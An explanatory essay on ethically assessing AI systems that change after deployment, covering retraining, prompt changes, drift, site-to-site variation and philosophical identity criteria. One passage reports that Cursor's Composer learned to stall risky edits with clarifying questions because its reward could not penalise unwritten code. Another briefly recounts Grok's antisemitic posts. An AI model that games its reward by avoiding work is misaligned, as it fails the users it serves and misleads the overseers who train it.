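# What to assess ethically when an AI system keeps changing after deployment

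## What can change after an AI system is deployed

An ethical assessment of an AI system is a judgment about whether it is acceptable to build, sell or use that system, and on what conditions. Developers, hospitals, public authorities and outside auditors make these assessments, often before release, by considering matters such as safety, fairness and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Many systems keep changing after they are assessed. Makers retrain them and rewrite their instructions, customers use them for new tasks, and the people whose cases they process change too. It can then become unclear what the original assessment covered and whether its conclusion still holds.

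A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory through which people use it. The *unit of ethical assessment* is the thing a moral verdict is about, and its boundaries determine what evidence counts and when the verdict stops applying. Hardly anyone needs this term to assess a kettle, but an AI system has several possible units, which change at different speeds and are changed by different people.

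### What the choice of unit decides

An assessor of software that helps a large public employer choose among job applicants could assess the model alone or the whole hiring procedure. The relevant evidence about the model is its error rate, overall and for each group of applicants. Assessing the procedure also requires finding out whether recruiters ever overrule the software and what rejected applicants can do about the decision. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a real assessment of a recruitment system in a public-sector organisation. It argues that technical assessments often treat AI systems as "monolithic artifacts", scoring accuracy or bias with no structured account of the decision process around them. The method it describes maps how information moves between models, users and two formal roles in the EU's AI Act: the provider,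 who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) catalogues 791 measures for AI ethics, of which 57.3% target the model and 42.6% its output. Among the fairness measures, 87.5% assess one or the other. Transparency is a partial exception, since about a third of its measures also cover the interaction between the user and the output. These figures suggest which tools an assessor will find available. They don't show that the model is the right unit to assess, since they count what researchers have built, and a model is easier to measure than a hiring department.

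The unit of assessment also determines who has to consider the verdict: the developer for a verdict on the model, the hospital for a verdict on how it uses the model, and whoever approves updates for a verdict on the update process.

How long an ethical finding stays valid depends on what was assessed. A finding about one set of weights can hold for as long as those weights exist, though it may be of little use once they are running inside a different product. A finding about how a hospital uses a system lapses when the hospital changes that use, even if the software stays the same. Regulators have had to take a position on this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

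### Kinds of change

The most obvious change is to the weights. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its model Composer on the reactions of its own users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into a reward signal, uses it to adjust all the weights, and deploys the new version if it passes a set of tests. Each round takes about five hours. Some rounds have taught the model unwanted habits. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the scoring could not penalise it for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring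 and changed the reward.

Retraining can change more than a model's parameters. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) also counts as retraining a switch to a different family of models or a change in the task the model performs, such as from classifying into two categories to classifying into many. Ferrario therefore calls retraining a form of redesign.

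Everything around the weights can change while the weights stay put. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.
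- On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful.
- On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives ahead of the user's own words. When staff later removed prompt lines one by one to measure their effect, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

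None of this affected the model that outside developers use through Anthropic's programming interface, so anyone testing it there would have missed all three. The consequences can be worse than poor code. After the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler", its maker xAI's own diagnosis was that the fault lay in a system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

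An AI system can also become less accurate without being modified, because the conditions in which it is used change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 analysis of EU rules, lists shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions as causes that gradually reduce a static model's accuracy. For example, if a hospital adopts a better treatment for heart failure, a model that learned survival rates under the old treatment will make less accurate predictions for patients who get the new one. This decline is easy to miss. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it because gradual degradation does not count as a reportable event.

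An AI system can be put to a new use without any technical change. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, has an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need in a rehabilitation facility. In a 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman reported that after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020, the prediction turned from a guide into a target. Internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and former employees said they could be disciplined for missing it. Several of them had found the algorithm helpful but objected to how managers applied it. The company replied that it uses the tool only to help inform families and care providers, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

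A staff rule can change while the system's use stays the same, unlike at NaviHealth, where a new use and a new rule came together. British police forces use face-matching software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher confidence threshold for showing a match, which significantly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the police withdrew the order the following month. The threshold could equally be classed as a software setting, but it is a rule of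 the deploying organisation in that the police chose it and later withdrew it.

### Which products keep learning

Few products on the market in 2026 seem to learn continuously. Cursor has two, Composer and Tab. Tab suggests code as the programmer types, and Cursor says that rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Even Composer's learning is not strictly continuous, because it happens through a rapid series of fixed versions, each of which has to pass tests before users get it.

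Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a given model name will never change and that any updated version will get a new name. The company may still alter the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word). It warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, so a customer who keeps using the same named model may still see the system's behaviour change.

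Medical AI changes even less after deployment. The FDA had authorised over 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and makers generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. US law lets manufacturers agree a plan for certain changes with the FDA in advance, but *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. China does not allow devices to keep learning in use, and its regulator requires identical inputs to produce identical results, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* observes that an update in the EU may trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

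### Change over time and difference between copies

The usual worry about adaptive systems is that they will change into something other than what a regulator approved. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, accept that worry and add another. The usual worry concerns *diachronic change*, which they call diachronic evolution and which is change in one system over time. For example, a system may respond to the same input more accurately in June than it did in January, or with a bias it did not have before. The added worry concerns *synchronic variation*, which is difference between copies of a system at different sites at the same time.

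Copies of an AI system become different from one another when each learns from data at the site where it is used. Hospitals, for example, differ in their patients, in how they record data and in how staff use the software, so each copy learns from different examples. Even small differences between datasets can have large effects on what a model learns. Eventually, two copies of the same product are likely to give different answers about the same patient.

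If a hundred copies of a system learn locally, a regulator has to follow a hundred histories instead of the one history of a single updated system. Having more copies also makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong and discredit the rest. Consent becomes harder too, because a patient who moves between hospitals may face different risks from what is nominally the same robotic surgery system. General information about the product will not cover those risks, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what they are for a particular copy.

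Change over time (diachronic change) and differences between sites differ most in their implications for fairness. Hatherley and Sparrow see no equity problem in diachronic change as such, provided that regulation keeps the system improving for everyone. With local learning, however, one hospital's copy can stall while others improve, until its patients are in effect getting an obsolete product.

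Federated learning can keep all the copies alike by training on data that stay at each site and combining the results into a shared model. This requires computing infrastructure that many hospitals may not be able to afford and, for implants, a data connection that a hacker could exploit. Ruling out differences between copies (synchronic variation) also means choosing between groups of patients, because a shared model may be worse for some of them. It can be mediocre at many sites, or work well only for the largest group, whereas a copy that has adapted to a minority population may serve that population better than any general model would.

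Hatherley and Sparrow concede that clinicians already cope with equipment that differs between hospitals and tests that improve every year, but argue that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can keep up with. This is a prediction based on how such systems learn. Medical devices have mostly been locked, so there has been little local divergence to observe.

Copies can differ without any local learning, though. The three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic writes that the overall effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Cursor tests versions of Composer against each other on live users. According to Jackson and colleagues, it is also exploring ways to tailor the model to particular organisations, which would be deliberate synchronic variation.

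### The triage case

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) uses a case that combines nearly every kind of change to illustrate how hard it can be to say whether an updated system is still the same one.

A company develops an AI system for the emergency department of a hospital in an EU country. The system sorts incoming patients into low and high priority, and the result feeds into a triage process that aims to save as many years of life as possible and make the best use of emergency resources. The company tested the system extensively before selling it, the system is officially certified, and at first its performance is stable.

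Then a respiratory disease breaks out and hits older patients hardest. The hospital's patients no longer resemble those in the data used to build the system. For about a month, the provider updates the system overnight by retraining the core model on new hospital data. It also introduces different fairness constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and adds counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a patient to get another result. For example, a patient's priority would have been high if the patient had been ten years older, with an illness-severity score below four. Meanwhile, the hospital's data engineers modify the system further through a dedicated interface, outside the provider's direct oversight.

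A later review of patient charts finds that the counterfactual explanations and the model's results for different patients now line up in a way that makes the explanations uninformative, and clinicians can no longer use them in conversations with patients' families. The provider insists that the system is still "the same", and its accuracy has stayed stable. Many clinicians believe that it differs substantially from the original version and needs a full and costly reassessment, and some say they no longer trust it. The dispute reaches the hospital's management. Patient advocacy groups and journalists start to investigate because the provider has sold licences for the system to twelve healthcare institutions in the same country.

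### The candidate units

An ethical verdict on the triage case could be about any of five things. The first is the designed artifact, an object that people intentionally made to serve a purpose. Here it could be the model alone or the whole AI system, followed through its updates. The second is the sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people and social rules it depends on to function, here the clinicians, the engineers and the triage rules. The third is the practice of emergency medicine, a socially established cooperative activity with its own goods and standards of excellence. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) bases one of its three kinds of ethics on how AI affects such practices. The fourth is a process. On the process view, AI is a course of events from which both "the AI" and its users emerge, not a finished thing that those events happen to. The fifth is the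 procedure for changing the system, which covers who may retrain or modify it, on what data, and after which checks.

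## The designed artifact as the unit

The basic case for making the designed artifact the unit of assessment is that an AI system, like a lift, is made by people whose choices affect others who had no say in them. For an AI system, those choices are what to train it on and what to train it to do. A safety inspector who approves a lift is judging the lift itself, and needs to know what load it must carry, but not who will ride in it or why.

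Some moral objections to AI are really objections to the practice it is used in. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, point out that ventilators run on electricity, but "electricity ethics" would be little help in deciding when to switch one off. AI can be just as incidental. If the police should not act on predictions of who will reoffend, the objection is to the policing, and it applies whether the predictions come from a model or from a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers. But a model trained on the records of a biased society can also have a fault that the toy lacks, and the artifact view is meant for faults like that.

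### Structure, function and use plan

A stone can have the same weight and shape as a hammer head, but only the hammer can be a bad hammer. Philosophers of technology explain this by saying that artifacts have a dual nature. *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* describes an artifact as a physical structure that someone designed, with a function that nobody can state without mentioning what people want from it.

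Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, uses this idea against the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who holds that technology is morally neutral. Pitt sees bricks and pavement in a bridge and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Heyndels answers that a purely physical description leaves out the bridge's function too. Physics can describe a car that will not start, but calling it broken requires some knowledge of what cars are for. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a model is morally neutral because fairness can't be seen in its several billion weights, since its function as a triage tool can't be seen there either.

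An artifact's structure is connected to its function by a *use plan*, an account of how people should use the artifact to achieve its purpose. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, give the example of a blow-dryer, which the user plugs in, switches on, moves about until the hair is dry, switches off and puts away. They argue that making such plans is most of what designers do. A designer starts from a goal that users have, works out a series of actions that would achieve it, and describes a new object only if the actions require one. The designer then has to communicate the plan to users, through a manual, a training course or simply the shape of a handle.

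The plan distinguishes an artifact's functions from everything else it does. Vermaas and Houkes define a function as a physical capacity that people believe the artifact has and believe will help to achieve the plan's goal. A saw makes sawdust whenever anyone uses it, but that is not one of its functions, because making sawdust is not normally the goal of a plan for using a saw. A sophisticated saw does not have the function of proving its designer's skill either, even if the designer hoped that it would.

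Use is *proper* when it follows the designer's plan and *rational* when it is a sensible means to the user's goal. One of the two philosophers found that the noise of a blow-dryer soothes a baby, and using one for that purpose is rational but improper. Using one to dry one's hair in the shower is neither rational nor proper. Proper use can also turn out badly if the plan is less safe or effective than the designer thinks. An assessor of AI should probably worry most about this case, since users who follow the instructions have no warning.

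Vermaas and Houkes concede that their account seems less suited to software, whose designers may concentrate on what a program should do and give much less thought to a plan for using it. This matters more now than in 2003. A triage system comes with a fairly definite plan, in which users enter certain measurements, read off a priority and pass it to the triage team. A general-purpose chatbot gives users a text box and a much vaguer plan. The vaguer the plan, the harder it is to say what counts as proper use, and therefore how good the artifact is.

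Even a definite plan does not settle the moral question. The chapter *Use plans* describes standards for evaluating plans, mainly effectiveness and efficiency, which are not moral standards. Bars across a city bench can be very effective at stopping homeless people from sleeping on it, but their effectiveness does not show that installing them is right.

### When an artifact embodies a value

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) propose that an artifact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and, because of that design, it tends to promote the value when people use it properly.

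A sea dike embodies the value of safety because engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and that design does keep people safe. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody the disvalue of killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread and killing is no part of its use plan. A badly designed pacemaker is meant to serve the patient's well-being, but it does not embody that value because it does nothing for the patient's well-being.

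The value also has to be close to the function. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller quotes Kroes and van de Poel, who say that a dike's function, protection from flooding, can hardly be told apart from the value of safety. A knife's function is easy to separate from the value of health. Cutting bread may help someone stay healthy, but nobody designs ordinary knives for that purpose. By the same standard, a company could not claim that its calendar assistant embodies human flourishing on the grounds that organised people flourish.

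The word "because" in the condition rules out luck. Suppose a company adds a constraint to its hiring software to make it treat men and women equally, but the constraint does not work. This year men and women do equally well anyway, because the applicants happen to be evenly matched. The company designed the software for fairness and the results look fair, but the software does not embody fairness, and next year's results may be very different.

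### Intended, embodied and realized values

An *intended value* is one that designers hope their product will serve. An *embodied value* is one that the product was designed for and, because of that design, promotes when people use it properly. A *realized value* is one that the product actually serves or harms in use. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, notes that the context of use helps determine whether an embodied value is realized. A well-made pacemaker does no good if the surgeon connects it wrongly, and a system that keeps learning may lose a value that its designers built in.

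The case for judging an artifact by its embodied values, rather than by the values its designers intended or those realized in use, rests on what philosophers call the *wrong kind of reasons* problem. If a thing is valuable, people have reasons to favour it, but not every reason to favour a thing comes from the thing itself. Someone who has promised an ugly vase to a friend has a reason not to smash it, but that reason comes from the promise. Likewise, designers' good intentions are a reason to think well of the designers rather than the artifact. One fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the owner may have misused it or the circumstances may have been highly unusual. A series of crashes among owners who followed the instructions would be much better evidence that the car itself is unsafe.

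### What the view offers an assessor

An assessor who relies on realized values alone has to wait until people get hurt. Assessors can inspect a design earlier, and Miller suggests two ways to find the values in it. One is to read the design documents. Those for a computer game that teaches girls to program, for example, list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. The other is to look for physical features that a value-laden function requires and that have no other reasonable justification. This test is hard to meet, because a city can usually say that the bars on its benches are armrests. It will probably identify values in few AI systems, because most of their components serve many purposes at once. Trying these systems out according to their use plans is likely to reveal more.

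A verdict on the artifact is also clearly addressed to its designers, who can usually change it. Heyndels observes that developers can evade responsibility for a technology's bad consequences by claiming that technology is neutral. The artifact view removes this excuse by treating the design itself as open to ethical judgment.

The view also makes it possible to compare products. A hospital choosing between two triage systems can run both on the same past patients' records and see which misses more of the seriously ill. Comparing results from two hospitals that each already use one of the systems would be less informative, because their patients and staff differ.

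### Harm that nobody intended

Suppose a video site builds a recommender system to help viewers find things they will enjoy. The system learns to show them more of what they already watch. Over several months, many of them end up in filter bubbles, where they rarely encounter opinions that differ from their own. Research has to settle how often real recommenders do this, but the possibility alone is a problem for the account.

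On Kroes and van de Poel's condition, this recommender does not embody any disvalue, such as untruth or disrespect, because nobody designed it for that. This is hard to accept, because the excuses that might clear the self-driving car after one crash don't apply here. The viewers are using the system as its makers intended, and the harm is routine. Filter bubbles are a byproduct of the recommender, as sawdust is of a saw, and an ethical assessment should cover byproducts that harm people.

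The philosopher Michael Klenk would drop the intention condition. Tollon sets out the reasons and agrees with them:

- If an artifact's value depends on what its designers intended, the value can never change into a different one, although people put old things to new uses all the time.
- Intentions are hard to discover.
- Two engineers could make physically identical objects for different purposes, and it would be unclear whose intentions counted. This could easily happen with AI, since two companies can run copies of the same model for different ends.

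Intentions can be hard to discover, but this is not a decisive objection. Historians still argue over whether the planner Robert Moses ordered low bridges on Long Island out of racial prejudice, but Heyndels replies that they have ordinary methods for investigating such questions.

Klenk instead looks at *affordances*, the actions that an artifact makes available to people in given circumstances, as a chair affords sitting. The recommender makes it easy to hear only from people who agree with you, and that counts against it whatever its makers intended. But the bread knife affords killing, and so does a heavy saucepan. Without some way to rank affordances, ordinary objects would embody implausibly many disvalues.

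Tollon proposes ranking affordances by force, from those that merely invite an action to those that come closer to demanding it. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the rifle does so more forcefully. Similarly, a site that plays the next video unless the viewer stops it encourages further watching more forcefully than one that shows a list. But an affordance's force also depends on human psychology, including the biases that make people stick with a default. An assessor who measures it has to study the viewers as well as the recommender, so the work is very different from inspecting a lift.

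Heyndels considers harmful unintended functions as well as intended ones. One example is an HP camera, controversial in 2009, that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. On Heyndels's account, such a product can go against the value of fairness even if nobody meant it to, and its designers can be to blame for their ignorance, because people who make new technologies for wide use have a duty to assess the possible harm. However, any contribution to a larger system can count as an unintended function. Heyndels accepts that even a water bottle on a desk presumably contributes to the global economy. The camera's contribution stands out from the bottle's only because it is harmful, so the assessor has to identify the harm before using the account to evaluate the product.

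A defender of the original condition can keep it and say that the recommender embodies no disvalue but fails to embody a positive value that it ought to have, such as respect for truth. Once designers know that the harm keeps happening, they have to design against it, even if they never intended it. This answer does not fault the bread knife, and it gives the designers guidance. But a toaster does not embody respect for truth either. The difference is that the recommender's makers had an obligation that toaster makers do not have, so the verdict now depends more on the makers than on the artifact. The obligation also arises only after the harm has become apparent, so this approach cannot catch the harm in advance.

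The remaining option is to treat later use as redesign. Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a new use plan for an existing object and communicates it to others as a designer, even if the object stays the same. An unchanged object can then embody new values under a new plan. This fits the NaviHealth algorithm well, because the managers who turned its predictions into targets gave the staff a new use plan without needing to change the software. Heyndels similarly allows an artifact's value to change when most of its later uses differ morally from its original purpose. But counting uses seems too crude, because a few terrible uses can matter more than many harmless ones.

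Treating use as redesign does not help much with the recommender, because its viewers are following the original plan and nobody has adopted a plan for producing filter bubbles. It also increases the number of things to assess. If twelve hospitals each write their own plan for the same triage product, there are twelve artifacts, and the manufacturer is only one of the designers of each.

The best reason for keeping the intention condition is that it avoids blaming a bread knife for stabbings, but the use plan can do that without it. Stabbing someone is not proper use of a bread knife, whereas watching what the site recommends is proper use of the recommender. An assessor can therefore reserve the word "embodied" for values the designers aimed at, and still count against the artifact any harm that recurs when people use it properly. This account is less tidy but seems to get both cases right.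 It does not fully restore the early check, since filter bubbles take months to form and a test before release could miss them. It also gives little guidance on a chatbot whose use plan is almost empty.

On the artifact view, the triage system as first sold embodied the value of saving years of life if the company designed it for that purpose and its tests were sound. After the month of updates, the system does not embody transparency, because clinicians learn nothing useful from the explanations the provider added, even when they use them properly. In this respect, the system is like the badly designed pacemaker.

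## Keeping the artifact as the unit through updates

The claim that the triage system lost its transparency over a month of updates assumes that the same system existed before and after them. If every overnight update produced a new system, the old one ceased to exist rather than losing its transparency. Keeping the artifact as the unit of assessment therefore requires an *identity criterion*, a rule for when two things, or one thing at two times, count as the same.

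### The ship of Theseus

The Athenians preserved the ship of their hero Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. LibreTexts' *The Ship of Theseus* describes Thomas Hobbes's version, in which someone collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The repaired ship then has the continuous history, while the second has the original wood. An AI company can easily create the same puzzle by retraining a model for most customers and restoring the old weights for one who preferred them.

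The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) distinguishes two meanings of "same." *Qualitative identity* is exact resemblance, and *numerical identity* is being one thing rather than two. A pan that heats up stays numerically the same while its qualities change. Some philosophers add that the question "Is it the same?" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of thing meant. A girl who grows up is no longer a child, but she is the same human being.

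Some philosophers doubt that artifacts have identity criteria. Carrara and Vermaas (2008) trace this doubt to David Wiggins in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*. In Wiggins's view, cats and elms have such criteria because law-like processes govern how they come into existence, persist and die. No such processes govern a bicycle, which can survive being taken apart and having most of its parts replaced. Function does not provide identity criteria for artifacts either, since clocks all tell the time but work by radically different mechanisms.

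Under the strictest rule, an artifact would last only as long as all its parts do. A single training step would then end an AI system, because it changes the weights.

### Function, operational principle and normal configuration

Carrara and Vermaas answer Wiggins with "function+", which mainly involves adding two engineering notions to function. An artifact's *operational principle* is how its parts work together to achieve its purpose. A wing's shape and sharp trailing edge, for example, generate lift when the wing meets the air at an angle. An artifact's *normal configuration* is the general arrangement that engineers agree best embodies the principle, such as four wheels and a front-mounted engine for a car. Two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats can share a function, a principle and a configuration.

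Carrara and Vermaas made this modest proposal mainly to sort artifacts into kinds. They allowed that other additions to function might work, and preferred strict physical identity as the test of whether experts would treat two artifacts alike. They also noticed that classifying by function can separate things that engineers would group together. An old flatiron now used as a doorstop is physically unchanged, but if use determines function, it has become a different kind of artifact. By the same reasoning, NaviHealth's algorithm became a different artifact when its use changed.

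### Ferrario's two criteria

Ferrario adapted function+ to AI in 2025. AI systems have functions, but what counts as working correctly varies with the norms of the place where people use them, and there is no standard arrangement for a spam filter as there is for an electric kettle. Ferrario fills both gaps with *trustworthiness*, meaning how far a system meets commitments that its designers have set down. The theory has three elements:

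- The *techno-function* is what the designers made the system to do and with what resources, in the form "to predict X using Y". A more detailed description picks out a narrower kind of system.
- The *trustworthiness profile* is the full set of commitments, which Ferrario calls contracts. One might require accuracy above 90%, and another might cap the false positive rate across demographic groups at 7.5%. Different models can satisfy the same contract, so a system can survive a change of model.
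- The *trustworthiness level*, written τ(t), is a number that sums up how well the system meets its profile at time t.

Definition 5.1 of the 2025 paper combines them into two criteria. A system x is the same at times t₁ and t₂ if and only if it has the same techno-function and profile at both times and τₓ(t₁) = τₓ(t₂). Systems x and y are the same at a time t if and only if they have the same techno-function and profile at t and τₓ(t) = τᵧ(t).

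The criterion for a single time has some odd results. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that run different deep-learning models. If their profiles and overall levels match, they are identical "as sorting robots", even if they differ in accuracy or safety. Ferrario admits that the warehouse's managers, who know how much the machines differ in cost, find this hard to accept. Since there are two machines, "identical" cannot mean numerically identical here and seems closer to "interchangeable for this purpose". That is still useful to an assessor, who usually wants to know whether findings about one machine hold for the other.

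### The triage system and the airport systems

In 2026, Ferrario applied the criteria to the triage system. Adding fairness constraints and counterfactual explanations changed its profile, and the overnight retraining probably reflected a fall in its level. It was therefore no longer the same system, unless its contracts had provided for the changes in advance and its level function could accommodate the fall in accuracy. This conclusion supports the clinicians' position over the provider's.

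However, the paper first describes the triage system's accuracy as stable over time and later refers to "the observed accuracy drop". If accuracy was stable, the argument has to rest mainly on the profile. A changed profile would be enough, since the criterion requires all three elements to match, but it is not certain that the profile changed. Ferrario's 2025 paper treats adjustments to a model's outputs as one way of meeting an existing fairness contract. If the triage contracts already limited the gap between age groups, the new constraints helped to meet an existing commitment, but if the contracts did not mention age, the commitment was new. The case description does not include the contracts, so the verdict has to stay conditional.

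In the other case, national authorities want to buy face recognition systems for two airports from the same vendor, system A for one and system B for the other. The systems use the same open-source models, are equally accurate and have passed the same tests, but A is faster, and the vendor wants a much higher monthly fee for it. The authorities reply that speed hardly matters when passengers are queuing anyway. They regard A and B as the same product and want to pay the lower price for both. The vendor points to its own index of "system operational adequacy", on which A scores higher.

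On Ferrario's account, A and B can be the same if both have a contract about speed and their levels are equal when the authorities assess them. If the vendor's index is the level, A and B differ. But if the contract only required an answer within two seconds, and both systems managed that, they could have equal levels and count as the same. The theory shows exactly what the parties disagree about, but whoever writes the contracts and the level function largely decides the outcome. Here the vendor, which stands to gain from the higher fee, supplied the index.

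### Equal levels, tolerances and bands

Suppose the triage system's level is its accuracy, which is 0.90 on Monday and 0.91 after retraining on Tuesday. The levels differ, so Tuesday's system is a new one, even though the only change is that it makes fewer mistakes. On this reading, almost any retraining, including every improvement, would produce a new system.

If we repair this by allowing a small difference in accuracy, say 0.02, sameness is no longer *transitive*, as identity has to be: if a is b, and b is c, then a is c. For example, if three successive versions have accuracies of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the second matches each of the others, but the first and third do not match each other. If an approval passes from each version to the next whenever the two match, ten updates that each lose 0.02 can take accuracy from 0.92 to 0.72 without triggering a new assessment.

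Ferrario anticipates this problem. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Ferrario rejects rules based on the distance between levels, because they easily violate transitivity, and keeps strict equality. But the levels can be coarse. In Ferrario's toy example, accuracy of at least 0.9 gives a level of 1, accuracy from 0.7 up to 0.9 gives 0.5, and anything lower gives 0. Two versions have equal levels whenever they fall in the same band. This restores transitivity, since each accuracy falls in only one band, but it gives accuracies of 0.899 and 0.901 different levels.

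| Accuracy of the two versions | Accuracy must be equal | Gap of up to 0.02 allowed | Bands with cuts at 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.91 | Different | Same | Same |
| 0.92 and 0.90 | Different | Same | Same |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | Different | Same | Different |
| 0.92 and 0.88 | Different | Different | Different |
| 0.901 and 0.899 | Different | Same | Different |
| 0.899 and 0.70 | Different | Different | Same |

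In a test on 1,000 patients, the difference between 0.899 and 0.901 is two patients. Chance alone typically moves a result in this range by about 0.01, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse the order.

Ferrario answers a related worry, that systems would flicker in and out of existence, by saying that people can define the level function so that small variations do not affect it. That works in the middle of a band but not at its edge, and no other function could avoid the problem. If no small step ever changed the level, enough of them could take a system from perfect accuracy to none without changing its level. Any transitive rule that separates good systems from bad ones on a continuous scale must therefore separate some that are nearly alike. Few people mind that speed limits have the same arbitrary edge, but crossing a speed limit does not change the driver's identity.

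Carrara and Gaio, in *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria*, discuss another repair, which keeps the tolerance and looks for a transitive relation close to it. One method, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, adds matches until the relation is transitive. All three versions then count as the same system, and it remains the same system through any slow decline. Williamson's other method removes matches instead, but the numbers give no basis for grouping 0.90 with 0.92 rather than with 0.88.

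Rafael De Clercq and Leon Horsten allow both additions and removals and choose the relation that needs the fewest changes. With three versions, adding one match and removing one are tied. If the provider then releases a fourth version at 0.86, the tie disappears, and the best solution is to cut between 0.90 and 0.88. Whether those two versions were the same system would then depend on a later release. Carrara and Gaio accept that such judgments vary with context. Their main example is colour, where two samples that look alike may seem different beside other samples. Such variation is harder to accept for a product that a hospital has already approved.

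Ferrario also compares a fall in level to taking a watch apart. In this comparison, the gears on the table are not the watch, and reassembling them produces a different watch from the same parts. Most owners would probably disagree and say it was the same watch.

One of Ferrario's examples fits this reply but not the definition. A fitness app develops a bias and its level falls, so engineers replace the model, keep the profile and restore the original level. Ferrario concludes that the original app did not persist. But definition 5.1 compares only two times, and the app has the same function, profile and level before the fault and after the repair, so by that definition it did persist. Ferrario's commentary mentions a continuous path between the two times, and the conclusion would follow if the level had to stay constant along that path. But then even a temporary drop in level would permanently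 end a system's existence.

The 2026 paper recommends a single composite level with a few broad bands, like a car's safety rating, so that strength in one respect can offset weakness in another. This makes the theory easier to use but creates a moral problem. Suppose the level is the average of an accuracy score and a fairness score, both 0.90. An update raises accuracy to 0.94 and lowers fairness to 0.86. The average is unchanged, so the system still counts as the same, but some group of patients is now worse off. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify their weightings, which would help an auditor spot the trade-off. A minimum score for each contract would keep the worst trade-offs from going unnoticed.

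### Faulty but still the same

A system that performs badly does not have to be a different system. Wang, Guarino and colleagues, in *Towards an Ontology of Software*, tie the identity of software to what its makers intend it to do. They distinguish several things that people call software:

- *Code* is a text, and any change to the text makes it different code.
- A *program* lasts while its makers intend it to meet the same specification of what happens inside the computer.
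- A *software system*, in their narrower sense, depends in the same way on a specification of how the machine behaves towards the outside world.
- A *software product* depends on the effects that its makers want in the world, given a certain type of machine and certain assumptions about the setting.

A program that fails to meet its specification is still the same program, though a faulty one. The artifact view accounts for this better than Ferrario's criterion does. If a system ceased to exist whenever its level fell, no system could get worse, and a hospital could not complain that its triage system had deteriorated. Ferrario could answer that the hospital's real complaint is that it no longer has the system it paid for.

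The distinctions also suggest that both sides of the triage dispute may be right. The new explanations changed what the machine shows clinicians, so the clinicians have a new software system. The product still has the same purpose, so the provider can call it the same product. But if a product's identity depends on intentions, its outputs could become no better than guesses and it would still be the same product. Its identity helps people keep track of it but doesn't show that it is still acceptable.

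### Whether an assessor needs sameness

A system can become wrong to use even if it hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues draw on a model from software engineering in which a program achieves its purpose only if the machine behaves as specified and certain assumptions about the world hold. An epidemic can make those assumptions false while the machine behaves as before. Using an unchanged triage system could also become wrong if another system became available that misses half as many seriously ill patients.

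A new system can also be fine to use. If an update raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 and makes nothing else worse, the result is a new system under strict equality, but the reasons for approving the old one apply even more strongly. Sameness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an ethical verdict to carry over. That depends on whether the reasons for the verdict still hold.

Identity still matters for record-keeping. Someone has to connect an incident in March with a test in January, and to know which hospitals have the version that failed. A product name and version number are usually enough for that, without a theory of when a system ceases to exist.

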